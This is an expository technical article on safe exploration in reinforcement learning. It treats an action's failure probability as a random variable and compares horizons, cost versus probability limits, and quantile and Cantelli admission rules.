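# Treating the probability of safety as a random variable in safe exploration

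## Failure probabilities and beliefs about them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding serious failures while the agent is still learning. At the start, the agent does not know which actions are dangerous, and it finds out partly by taking them. One family of methods treats the probability that an action is safe as a random variable. The agent keeps a distribution over the possible values of that probability, rather than a single estimate such as 95 percent. The distribution is usually wide at first and narrows as the agent collects data.

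The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot. The agent picks an action, then receives a numerical reward as the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible new states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. A run with a definite end is called an episode. The goal is to find a policy with a high expected return, but the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent therefore has to explore, trying actions that may turn out badly in order to learn their effects.

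Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they learn efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most of those proofs assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state. This assumption lets the agent recover from every mistake, but a robot helicopter can't recover from a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift may be unable to get back up. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover, where safety "on average" is of little use because a single violation may end the mission. They require safety throughout training, including the early part, when the agent knows least about its surroundings.

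### Counting failures

The failure probability, p, is the chance that taking a given action in a given state leads to an unsafe event within a set number of steps, called the horizon. For example, p could be the chance of a crash within the next ten steps. The safe probability is 1 − p. When the horizon is longer than one step, p also depends on the policy the agent follows after the action. For a given environment and policy, p is a fixed number that the agent doesn't know. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, given the data so far and a prior, which is the distribution it held before seeing any data.

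For yes/no events, beliefs about the probability are usually represented by a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the updating rule for an unknown success probability, and the same rule applies to failures with the labels swapped. If the belief about the failure probability p is Beta(a, b), one observed failure changes it to Beta(a + 1, b), and one safe outcome changes it to Beta(a, b + 1). The parameters therefore act as counts, with the prior supplying some imaginary observations at the start. The mean is a/(a + b), and the distribution tightens around it as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every value of p as equally plausible. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same p and that attempts are independent given p. If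 the agent changes its policy partway through, the old counts may describe a different p.

A method can use a Beta distribution and still ignore its width. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a self-driving system that puts a Beta prior on the probability that each action is safe in each state, with parameters 0.05 for safe and 5 for unsafe. The initial estimate is therefore about 99 percent unsafe for every action. Each human demonstration of an action adds one to its safe parameter, so five demonstrations bring the estimate to about one half. The system stores only the mean in its table, so two entries with the same mean are identical even if one is based on much more evidence.

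The mean of a belief about an action's failure probability doesn't show how much evidence the belief is based on. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior for each of two actions. After 18 attempts at the first action with no failures, its belief is Beta(1, 19). After 998 attempts at the second with 49 failures, its belief is Beta(50, 950). Both beliefs have a mean of 0.05.

| | Little-tried action, Beta(1, 19) | Well-tried action, Beta(50, 950) |
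|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | about 0.048 | about 0.007 |
| Chance that p exceeds 0.1 | about 0.135 | less than one in a million |
| Mean after one further failure | about 0.095 | about 0.051 |

The standard deviation comes from the Beta variance, ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). The 0.135 is the integral of the Beta(1, 19) density, 19(1 − p)^18, from 0.1 to 1, which equals 0.9^19. So there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the little-tried action's failure probability is more than twice its mean. The belief is also lopsided, since by the same formula the chance that p lies below its mean of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62 percent. The little-tried action is probably safer than the well-tried one, but it could also be much more dangerous. Which of the two an agent should allow depends on how the designer words the safety requirement.

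Russo and colleagues use a similar pair, Beta(400, 600) and Beta(4, 6), for the success rates of two actions. Both have mean 0.4, and a third action has a well-established rate near 0.6. In their problem a failure means only a missed reward, so the wider belief, Beta(4, 6), is a reason to try that action, because it might turn out to be the best. When p is the chance of a crash, the agent can still learn from trying the action, but the attempt may cause a crash.

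### Missing data and plain chance

The width of a belief measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Its most important property in practice is that more data can, in principle, reduce it, as noted in *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning. Outcome randomness, also called aleatoric uncertainty, remains even when the agent knows every probability exactly. O'Donoghue (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. As flips accumulate, the belief about the probability of heads converges on the true value, but the next flip remains just as random.

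The two are easy to confuse when failure is a yes/no outcome, because the mean fully determines the distribution of a single attempt's outcome. Under either belief in the table, an agent predicts that the next attempt will fail with probability 0.05. A learner that models the distribution of that outcome, however flexible the model, gives the same answer for both actions, and we can't tell from the answer whether it is based on 18 attempts or 998.

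The variance of the outcome doesn't distinguish the two actions either, because it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both. The variance of the belief accounts for about 0.0023 of this for the little-tried action and 0.00005 for the well-tried one. The rest is outcome randomness, which makes up about 95 percent of the total even for the little-tried action.

The two beliefs give different probabilities of repeated failure. The chance that the next two attempts both fail is the mean of p², which is about 0.0048 for the little-tried action and 0.0025 for the well-tried one. A failure on the first attempt is evidence that p is high, and this evidence is strong for the little-tried action. Treating p as exactly 0.05 gives 0.0025 for both actions, which understates the risk of a double failure by nearly half for the little-tried one.

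Many safe reinforcement learning methods give the agent a cost for each unsafe step and add up the costs over an episode, rather than treating safety as a yes/no event. The mean of this total does not determine its distribution, as the probability of a yes/no event does, so learning the distribution of outcomes is useful. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy with a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. They then evaluated policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with the same budget, running 100 episodes for each trained policy. The average cost of the worst tenth was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was an algorithm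 called CPO, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139.

That tail is a serious safety problem, but it is mostly separate from the problem of ignorance. Running another thousand episodes with the same policy would let the designer measure the tail more precisely, but shrinking it requires changing the policy.

### Two meanings of "distributional"

The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion, because "value distribution" has two meanings. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses it for the distribution of the random return, and stresses that this describes the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions rather than uncertainty about the environment. Most work called "distributional reinforcement learning" follows this usage. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023)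 uses the term for a belief about the expected return, which averages out the randomness of individual runs. This belief collapses to a point as data accumulate, while the distribution of the return generally does not. Readers therefore have to check which of the two a "distributional" safety method learns.

An agent that confuses the randomness of outcomes with uncertainty about their probabilities can keep choosing worse actions indefinitely. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows this with a small example. One action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and ½. The agent knows this and chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's belief and takes the action with the highest draw. Because the agent is certain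 of both expected rewards, it takes the better action every time. If it mistakenly draws from the distribution of outcomes instead, it draws a 1 for the first action half the time and chooses that action, at an average loss of ½ − ε. Over T steps the expected loss is at least ½(½ − ε)T, and it keeps growing because the agent has nothing left to learn. A safety method with the same fault could keep treating a 5 percent risk as unexplored after a million trials.

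An agent can keep both distributions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does so with several cost critics, learned functions that predict the future cost of an action in a given state. Each critic outputs quantiles that describe how the cost varies from run to run. Disagreement between the critics serves as an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. According to *BCPPO* (2026), which also trains a group of cost critics, disagreement can come from limited data or unstable training, and it does not prove that an action is unsafe.

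### The objection to best estimates

Moldovan and Abbeel objected that earlier safe exploration methods, by Hans and colleagues in 2008 and Geramifard and colleagues in 2011, judged safety from the best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate. They treat the transition probabilities as random, and their belief is a distribution over whole environments. A policy is safe at level δ if an agent forced to stop exploring at a random moment can return to its starting state with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief.

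Averaging the environments first and then checking safety gives a different answer. Suppose a robot can drive down into a pit with a ramp, and the ramp either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability one half. A robot that keeps trying eventually gets out, so the pit counts as perfectly safe in that model. But there is actually a one-half probability that the robot is stuck permanently. The averaged model is right about a single attempt but wrong about repeated ones, because it treats the attempts as independent when they all depend on the same unknown fact about the ramp. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example, with two equally likely environments and a policy that is unsafe under the belief but safe under the average.

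Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that covers every case. They therefore went back to the averaged model and subtracted a penalty for each state and action, which is larger where the transition probabilities are more uncertain and zero where the agent knows them. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of getting home. For the pit, the averaged model gives a chance of 1, the true chance is one half, and the bound is 0. An agent that relies on the bound will not overestimate its chance of escaping by the ramp, but it may also reject actions that meet the safety level.

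Another weakness of keeping separate counts for each action is that the agent learns nothing about an action until it has tried it. Moldovan and Abbeel let the uncertainty be correlated across states, so that evidence about one state changes the belief about another, and they considered this critical for safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) built on the same idea for environments with deterministic transitions. Its algorithm starts from a set of points known to be safe and works cautiously outward, and it was tested on a task in which a rover explores an unknown map.

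## Writing the safety requirement: event, horizon, tolerance and confidence

A requirement such as "the failure probability must stay below 0.1" is ambiguous until the designer specifies which event counts as a failure, how far ahead to look, and how the agent will behave after the action being evaluated. These choices can greatly change the probability. For example, a robot with a 0.001 chance of falling at each step has a failure probability of 0.001 over one step but about 0.63 over a thousand steps (1 − 0.999^1000). The designer must also choose a tolerance, the highest acceptable failure probability, and decide how confident the agent must be that the true probability is below it.

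### The event and the follow-up policy

Most methods define the event with a yes/no label on states. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers can rarely specify in advance all the conditions that lead to a failure, but can easily recognise the failure itself, such as a robot that has fallen or a hand that has dropped an object. In its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the agent receives only this label and has to learn which earlier states and actions tend to lead to failure. On a physical robot, the label has to come from some measurement. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), which trains a robot arm to insert a USB plug, lists force thresholds, keep-out regions and failure annotations as sources.

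The safety label is often a proxy for the harm. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) trains a simulated lunar lander and counts an episode as unsafe if the speed ever reaches 0.9 in the simulator's units. A lander can stay under that speed and still tip over, or exceed it high above the ground and land undamaged. Anything the agent learns about p is therefore about staying under that speed, not about avoiding damage.

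The failure probability of an action also depends on what the agent does next. Driving towards a wall is safe if the agent brakes at the next step and dangerous if it doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The first contains the states from which a particular policy keeps the failure probability within the tolerance. The second contains the states from which at least one policy could do so, which include all those in the first set. In states that are only in the second set, the agent is safe only if it switches to a safer policy.

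Methods differ in which policy they assume the agent will follow after the action being assessed. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) presents Risk-aware Cautious RL, which computes an action's risk assuming the agent will then take the actions it currently believes to be safest. This gives a low estimate, which is reasonable if a recovery policy (a separate policy that takes over when the agent refuses a proposed action) does take those actions. If the agent goes back to pursuing reward, its actual risk may be higher.

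SQRL assumes that the agent's later actions will all pass its safety check. Srinivasan and colleagues chose this assumption because their training data include runs by early, almost random policies, in which a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions followed it. The assumption is circular, since the risk estimate determines which actions the agent may take, and those actions determine the risk. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by estimating the success probability of one fixed policy, supplied in advance. The estimate holds only for that policy and has to be learned again if the policy changes.

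### Fixed windows, moving windows and discounting

The most direct choice of horizon is a fixed window, usually the whole episode. Chen and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state from step 0 to step T lies in the safe set. The tolerance δ then applies to the whole episode.

Mitta and colleagues instead use an m-step risk, the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, which is recalculated as the agent moves. It suits an agent that can only see a short distance ahead, but if m is smaller than the number of steps the agent needs to stop, the risk stays near zero until it is too late to brake. A limit on the m-step risk also doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. The robot with a per-step risk of 0.001 has a 20-step risk of about 0.02, so it meets a tolerance of 0.05 at every check but still fails in 63 percent of thousand-step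 runs.

SQRL uses a discount in place of a window. Its safety critic is a learned function that estimates future failure risk for a state and an action. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The critic Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the follow-up policy takes there, and E is the average over both. In a failure state the value is 1 and the calculation stops. Otherwise the value is γ times the average value one step later. An equation of this kind, which defines a value by the values one step later, is called a Bellman equation. It is convenient because the agent can learn from single steps without waiting for the end of the episode.

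If we unroll the equation, a failure that is certain to happen k steps away contributes γ^k. With γ = 0.95, a failure 20 steps away contributes about 0.36 and one 100 steps away about 0.006. For a constant per-step risk q, the equation gives Q = γq/(1 − γ + γq) in a safe state. The table applies each definition to the same robot.

| Definition of the risk | Value when each step has risk 0.001 |
|---|---|
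| Next step only | 0.001 |
| Next 20 steps | 0.020 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 0.019 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.090 |
| Next 1,000 steps | 0.63 |
| No end | 1 |

A discount of 0.95 therefore behaves much like a 20-step window for this robot. The tolerance means little unless the designer also states the discount. With γ = 0.95, a critic value of 0.05 corresponds to a per-step risk of about 0.0028, and a robot with that risk has a 94 percent chance of failing within a thousand steps. Methods such as Shithil and Liu's still use the discounted form six years after SQRL.

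Fontanari and colleagues correctly object that such a critic gives a discounted risk and not the probability of ever reaching a failure, but the discounted value is still the exact probability of a different event. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) proves that a safety value with the same kind of discount equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, if the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. One minus this value satisfies the SQRL equation. So γ = 0.95 describes an agent whose episode has a 5 percent chance of ending at every step, and 0.36 is the chance that the episode is still running when the failure would occur. Whether this is the right quantity depends on how close the length of the real task is to that of such an episode.

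SQRL's guarantee has the same limitation. Srinivasan and colleagues show that an agent restricted to actions below the threshold has a discounted failure probability within that threshold, but they need four assumptions. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover everything the agent meets in the new task, and every safe state must offer an action leading to another safe state. Finally, any action's chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step must be either zero or larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, this last assumption rules out the steady 0.001 risk in the table. They say their experiments don't rely on these assumptions, and there the threshold at least moves behaviour in the expected direction. In a simulated task with a narrow path between two lava pits, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took a long detour, and one with a threshold of 0.2 walked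 between the pits.

Removing the discount causes different problems. Over an unlimited horizon, any constant risk adds up to certain failure, as in the last row of the table. The equation also no longer determines the answer, because without γ a failure probability of 1 in every state satisfies it, whatever the environment. Fontanari and colleagues saw this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a network on failures alone, without discounting, and it classified every state they tested as unsafe at a 1 percent tolerance, although about a quarter of those states were safe at that level. They address this by adding a target set, such as a finish line, and estimating the probability of reaching it before failing. This probability is 1 at the target and 0 at a failure, and fixing these two values lets the equation determine the probabilities for all other states, provided the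 robot always eventually reaches the target or fails. Adding a target also changes the event, since success now means finishing the task safely.

Discounting gives distant events less weight, so it underestimates both the probability of failure and the probability of reaching a target safely. The first error is dangerous because it makes the agent look safer than it is, while the second is on the cautious side. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares estimates from a fixed discount with the true probability of reaching the target safely, and describes a compensation factor that makes the estimates much less conservative.

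### Limits on probability and limits on cost

Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms limit expected cumulative cost, such as the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode, instead of limiting the probability of failure directly. Chen and colleagues work out what a designer gains and loses by making this substitution.

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The sum of the chances of being unsafe at steps 0, 1, …, T is the expected number of unsafe steps. Equivalently, the policy must be safe for at least a fraction 1 − δ/(T + 1) of the episode on average. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work, and it lets a designer meet a probability limit with any standard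 algorithm for cost limits.

The converse is false. Suppose a lander exceeds the speed limit in 5 percent of episodes, each time for 100 steps. Its failure probability is 0.05, which meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 5, a hundred times the cost limit of 0.05. The two limits coincide for a failure that ends the episode, such as a crash, because an episode then contains at most one unsafe step. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for events that can last or recur.

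How much return the stricter limit can cost is the subject of their main theorem. Let P* be the best achievable return under the probability limit and P̂* the best under the cumulative one. Then

P̂* ≤ P* ≤ P̂* + λ̂* · δT/(T + 1).

The left side holds because every policy that meets the cumulative limit also meets the probability limit. For the right side, the proof loosens the cumulative limit until the average safe fraction only has to reach 1 − δ. Every (1 − δ)-safe policy meets this looser limit, so the best return under it is at least P*. The loosening changes the limit by δ − δ/(T + 1), or δT/(T + 1), and the strict limit's multiplier λ̂* bounds the return gained per unit of loosening. With a multiplier of 10, a tolerance of 0.05 and T = 20, the strict limit lowers the best return by at most about 0.48. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. The multiplier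 can rise as δ falls, so a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap.

In the lunar lander task, with a target of 95 percent safe episodes, a policy trained without a limit was safe in 84.3 percent of episodes on average. The cumulative version reached 89.0 percent, and two versions of the direct method reached 93.3 and 95.3 percent. By the paper's proposition, a policy that met the strict cumulative limit would have been safe at least 95 percent of the time. The 89.0 percent therefore reflects imperfect training or a looser budget than the proposition needs, and doesn't show that cumulative limits are inherently too weak. The results on CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, are more favourable to the direct method, which was safe 99.1 percent of the time with a mean return of 14.6, compared with 89.4 percent and 7.9 for the cumulative version.

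The direct method's training signal is noisy because it depends on every step of the episode. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a compromise based on sliding windows of N + 1 consecutive steps. An episode contains T + 1 − N such windows, and the expected number containing an unsafe step must be at most δ. With N = 0 this is the cumulative limit, and with N = T it is the whole-episode probability limit. By the union bound, the requirement implies the probability limit for any N. For brief violations, an intermediate N is stricter than either extreme, because one isolated unsafe step in the middle of a long episode makes N + 1 windows unsafe.

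All of these limits concern the true failure probability. They allow for random outcomes, but they don't specify what an agent should do while it is still unsure whether it meets them.

### Admission rules

An admission rule turns a belief about p into a decision to allow or refuse an action. The most lenient common rule allows the action if the mean of the belief is at most the tolerance. A stricter rule requires a minimum share of the belief, called the confidence level, to lie at or below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence level of 90 percent, the agent allows an action only if it believes with probability at least 0.9 that p ≤ 0.1. Equivalently, the belief's 90 percent quantile, the value with 90 percent of the belief below it, must be at most 0.1.

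Computing a quantile requires the full belief. The little-tried action from the earlier example has belief Beta(1, 19), so the chance that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^19. Setting this to 0.1 gives the 90 percent quantile, x = 1 − 0.1^(1/19) ≈ 0.114. In larger problems the agent may only have an approximate mean μ and standard deviation σ. A common shortcut is to compare μ + kσ with the tolerance, for some chosen k. If the belief were normal, k = 1.28 would correspond to 90 percent confidence. Beliefs about small probabilities usually have a long upper tail, so the normal formula can underestimate the quantile. At 99 percent confidence it gives 0.16 for the little-tried action, while the exact quantile is 0.215.

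Cantelli's inequality gives a multiple that is valid for any distribution with the given mean and variance. Let X be the uncertain quantity, and take any t > 0 and u ≥ 0. If X − μ is at least t, then X − μ + u is at least t + u, and its square is at least (t + u)². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Therefore

P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ E[(X − μ + u)²]/(t + u)² = (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

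The bound holds for every u, so we can choose the u that makes it smallest, which is u = σ²/t. Substituting this gives

P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting the right side to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solving for t gives t = σ√(C/(1 − C)). The agent can be at least C confident that p lies below μ + σ√(C/(1 − C)). This bound is 3σ above μ at 90 percent confidence and about 9.95σ above it at 99 percent. Mitta and colleagues use this rule with approximate means and variances, so their confidence levels are also approximate.

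The following table applies the rules to both actions from the earlier example. The agent allows an action if the value is at most 0.1.

| Rule | Little-tried action, Beta(1, 19) | Well-tried action, Beta(50, 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050, allow | 0.050, allow |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.098, allow | 0.057, allow |
| Exact 90% quantile | 0.114, refuse | 0.059, allow |
| Cantelli bound at 90% | 0.193, refuse | 0.071, allow |

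The Cantelli bound is much higher than the exact quantile because it must hold even for the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. For the little-tried action, that distribution puts 90 percent of the belief at 0.034 and 10 percent at 0.193. A Beta belief is very different, so an agent that has the full Beta distribution rules out useful actions unnecessarily if it relies on the inequality. With a uniform prior, an action with no failures passes the mean rule after 8 attempts, the exact quantile rule after 21 and the Cantelli rule after 38.

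The tolerance affects the amount of data needed much more than the confidence level does. Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 percent increases the number of failure-free attempts required from 21 to 43. Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 instead increases it to 229. This kind of evidence cannot show that a tolerance of zero has been met because, as Fontanari and colleagues point out, no finite number of trials can rule out an event that hasn't happened yet.

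Shithil and Liu instead set separate thresholds for estimated risk and epistemic uncertainty, and hand control to a recovery policy if either threshold is exceeded. They measure uncertainty on the logit scale, where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so the uncertainty threshold doesn't directly correspond to a confidence level. They set both thresholds using held-out data. Separate thresholds are practical when the uncertainty measure is only a rough indicator, and they let the designer see which one triggered the handover.

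However, separate thresholds don't account for how the mean and standard deviation combine. Suppose the limits are 0.1 for the mean and 0.02 for the standard deviation. After 38 attempts without a failure, the belief is Beta(1, 39), with mean 0.025 and standard deviation 0.024. The agent refuses the action, although the chance that p exceeds 0.1 is under 2 percent. After 298 attempts with 26 failures, the belief is Beta(27, 273), with mean 0.09 and standard deviation 0.016. The agent allows the action, although p has roughly a one-in-four chance of exceeding 0.1. A quantile rule would reverse both decisions.

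### When the spread should affect the decision

Mitta and colleagues argue that relying on expected risk alone can be unsafe, because an agent might choose an action whose expected risk is low but whose risk estimate it has little confidence in. Whether that choice is unsafe depends on how often the agent will use the action and how the harm adds up.

For a single use, the argument doesn't hold, because only the mean of the belief matters, and it is 0.05 for both actions. Refusing the little-tried action can even increase the risk. Suppose the only alternative is an action with 79 failures in 998 attempts, which gives the belief Beta(80, 920). This action passes the quantile rule because its 90 percent quantile is about 0.09, so the agent takes an 8 percent chance of failure instead of a 5 percent one.

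The same is true over many uses if the harm is proportional to the number of failures. Over 20 uses, each action has an expected 20 × 0.05 = 1 failure, but the distribution of the number of failures differs between the actions, as the next table shows.

| Over 20 uses | Little-tried action | Well-tried action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.49 | 0.36 |
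| Chance of four or more failures | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| Mean of the squared number of failures | 2.81 | 1.97 |

When two actions have the same mean failure probability, the little-tried one is more likely to finish without any failure. The chance of surviving 20 uses is (1 − p)^20, which is convex in p, so a belief spread over several values of p gives a higher average chance of survival than a belief concentrated at their mean. The agent almost always survives if the little-tried action is very safe, and probably fails if it is very dangerous, but it can fail only once if the first failure ends the run. The spread is therefore an advantage for an agent that cares only about avoiding a first crash.

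Li and colleagues build a complete method on this reasoning. Their agent averages the probability of staying safe over its belief about which task it faces, and overrides an action if the average falls below 1 − δ, with no separate penalty for spread. It averages over whole futures, in which the unknown task stays the same and the agent keeps learning about it, so it avoids the mistake of the averaged model in the earlier pit example. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, their agent had almost no violations, while an agent with a limit on expected cost still had some. These results come from three training runs per method, and the test tasks were similar to the training tasks, which is where an averaged belief should work best. The trained version also draws a single sample from an approximate belief at each step, so it only approximates the average in the theory.

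Caution towards spread therefore needs another justification. One is a limit that has to hold for the true value of p. A company that installs the same controller on a thousand robots might have to show that each manoeuvre fails less than 10 percent of the time. The little-tried action has a 13.5 percent chance of breaking that limit, and if it does, it will break it on every robot. The quantile rule suits this case well because, if the beliefs are accurate, at least nine in ten of the actions that pass at 90 percent confidence will meet the limit. The rule doesn't minimise the number of failures, so a designer who wants that needs a different rule.

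Caution also makes sense if harm grows faster than the number of failures. A laboratory may be able to repair three damaged grippers but have to abandon the project after a fourth. The little-tried action is then more than three times as likely to end the project within 20 uses. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the little-tried action's expected harm is about 40 percent higher in the last row of the table. This extra harm counts against its survival advantage, so the designer has to know whether the first failure causes most of the loss or later failures add substantially to it.

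Probably the most important justification in practice is that estimates are often too optimistic where data are scarce. The calculations above assume that the mean of the belief is correct on average. Shithil and Liu warn that learned models of a robot's environment can be too optimistic in unfamiliar regions, so that a safety filter classifies unsafe actions as safe. Fontanari and colleagues tested a shield that switched Hopper to a backup policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99 percent. At the noise level used in training, only 97.2 percent of runs succeeded, though this was better than the 90.8 percent without the shield. They attribute the shortfall from 99 percent to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the robot visited later.

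Choosing among many estimates adds to the optimism. Suppose ten actions each have a true failure probability of 0.05 and the agent has tried each one 20 times. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one action shows no failures, and an agent that picks the lowest observed failure rate will choose such an action and expect no risk. A Bayesian agent with a suitable prior corrects for this because the prior raises the estimate. An agent with a poor prior, or a neural network with no explicit prior, may not. Even Li and colleagues, who add no penalty for spread, train two safety critics and use the lower of the two safety values. Where spread indicates optimistic error, a margin for it corrects the mean. The size of the margin should then depend on the size of the errors, which the designer can find only by testing.

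### Spread as a reason to test

Spread also makes an action worth trying, as long as the agent can survive a failure and learn from it. Suppose an agent has to act 20 times and can switch between the two actions. If it always uses the well-tried action, the expected number of failures is one. If it starts with the little-tried action and switches permanently after the first failure, the expected number is only about 0.82. This is lower because the agent keeps using the little-tried action when it is very safe and usually switches early when it is dangerous.

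A quantile rule blocks this strategy at the start, even though the little-tried action needs only three more attempts without a failure to meet the 90 percent requirement. The belief gives a probability of 19/22, or about 0.86, that all three would succeed. A designer could let the agent make those attempts by setting a small allowance for test failures, separate from the limit for normal operation. This allowance is harder to justify when a single failure destroys the robot, since the agent then can't use what it learns.

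A refusal can also become permanent. Huh and Yang note that an agent that wrongly believes a state to be unsafe is unlikely to correct the mistake without exploring, because a safe policy avoids that state. Their agent therefore explores with the most aggressive policy that still satisfies its safety condition, which takes it to the edge of the known safe set. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly choose actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, in a training environment where failures are tolerable. Neither method accounts for the spread of the agent's belief about risk, so the agent may choose an action just below the threshold that it has already tried a thousand times, and learn almost nothing from another attempt.

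Under a uniform prior, an action the agent has never tried has a mean failure probability of one half, so at a tolerance of 0.1 every rule in this section forbids it. Mitta and colleagues found that when they set the risk limit too low for the agent's initial belief, the agent never tested actions that might have been the best. The first evidence in favour of a new action therefore has to come from another source, such as a more informative prior, data from similar actions, or a period of training in which failures do little damage.

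## Beliefs from counts in small environments

If an environment has only a few hundred or a few thousand states, an agent can keep counts for every action in every state and calculate its belief about risk from those counts. Mitta and colleagues do this with Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL). Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, but it has to learn where its actions lead. It starts with a prior, and the choice of prior affects the results at least as much as anything else in the method.

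### From transition counts to a belief about risk

An action often has more than two possible outcomes. A robot on a slippery grid that tries to move right may do so, or it may slip up, down or left, or stay where it is. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to this situation. It has a positive parameter αⱼ for each possible next state j, and each draw from it is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. RCRL keeps a separate Dirichlet distribution for each action in each state. When the action takes the agent to state k, the agent adds one to αₖ and leaves the other parameters unchanged. If α₀ is the sum of the parameters, then

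mean of pⱼ = αⱼ/α₀

variance of pⱼ = αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ)/(α₀²(α₀ + 1))

covariance of pⱼ and pₖ = −αⱼαₖ/(α₀²(α₀ + 1)).

The covariance is negative because the probabilities must add up to 1, so if one outcome is more likely, the others are less likely. When exactly one outcome is unsafe, with parameter αᵤ, the one-step risk is that outcome's probability, so the belief about the risk is Beta(αᵤ, α₀ − αᵤ).

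For a longer horizon, RCRL works backwards from the unsafe states:

Rₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σⱼ pⱼ Rₙ(sⱼ).

Here pⱼ is the probability that action a leads from s to sⱼ, and Rₙ(sⱼ) is the risk over the remaining n steps. It is 1 if sⱼ is unsafe, and 0 if sⱼ is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the risk of whichever action looks safest in sⱼ. RCRL picks these actions using the mean probabilities and then holds the choices fixed. The m-step risk is then a polynomial in the transition probabilities, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all paths to an unsafe state, and each path's probability is a product of transition probabilities.

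The exact distribution of this polynomial is awkward to compute, so RCRL approximates its mean and variance with the delta method, which replaces a curved function by a straight-line approximation around the mean. Suppose the agent is two cells away from the only unsafe cell nearby and moves towards it. Let x be the probability that it reaches the cell in between, and y the probability that it then slips into the unsafe cell while trying to retreat. The two-step risk is xy. Near the means x̄ and ȳ,

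xy ≈ x̄ȳ + ȳ(x − x̄) + x̄(y − ȳ).

The last two terms average to zero, so the approximate mean is x̄ȳ. RCRL treats the beliefs about x and y as independent because they belong to actions in different states, so the approximate variance is ȳ²Var(x) + x̄²Var(y). With more paths, the derivatives of the polynomial replace ȳ and x̄, and the sum also includes the covariances between outcomes of the same action.

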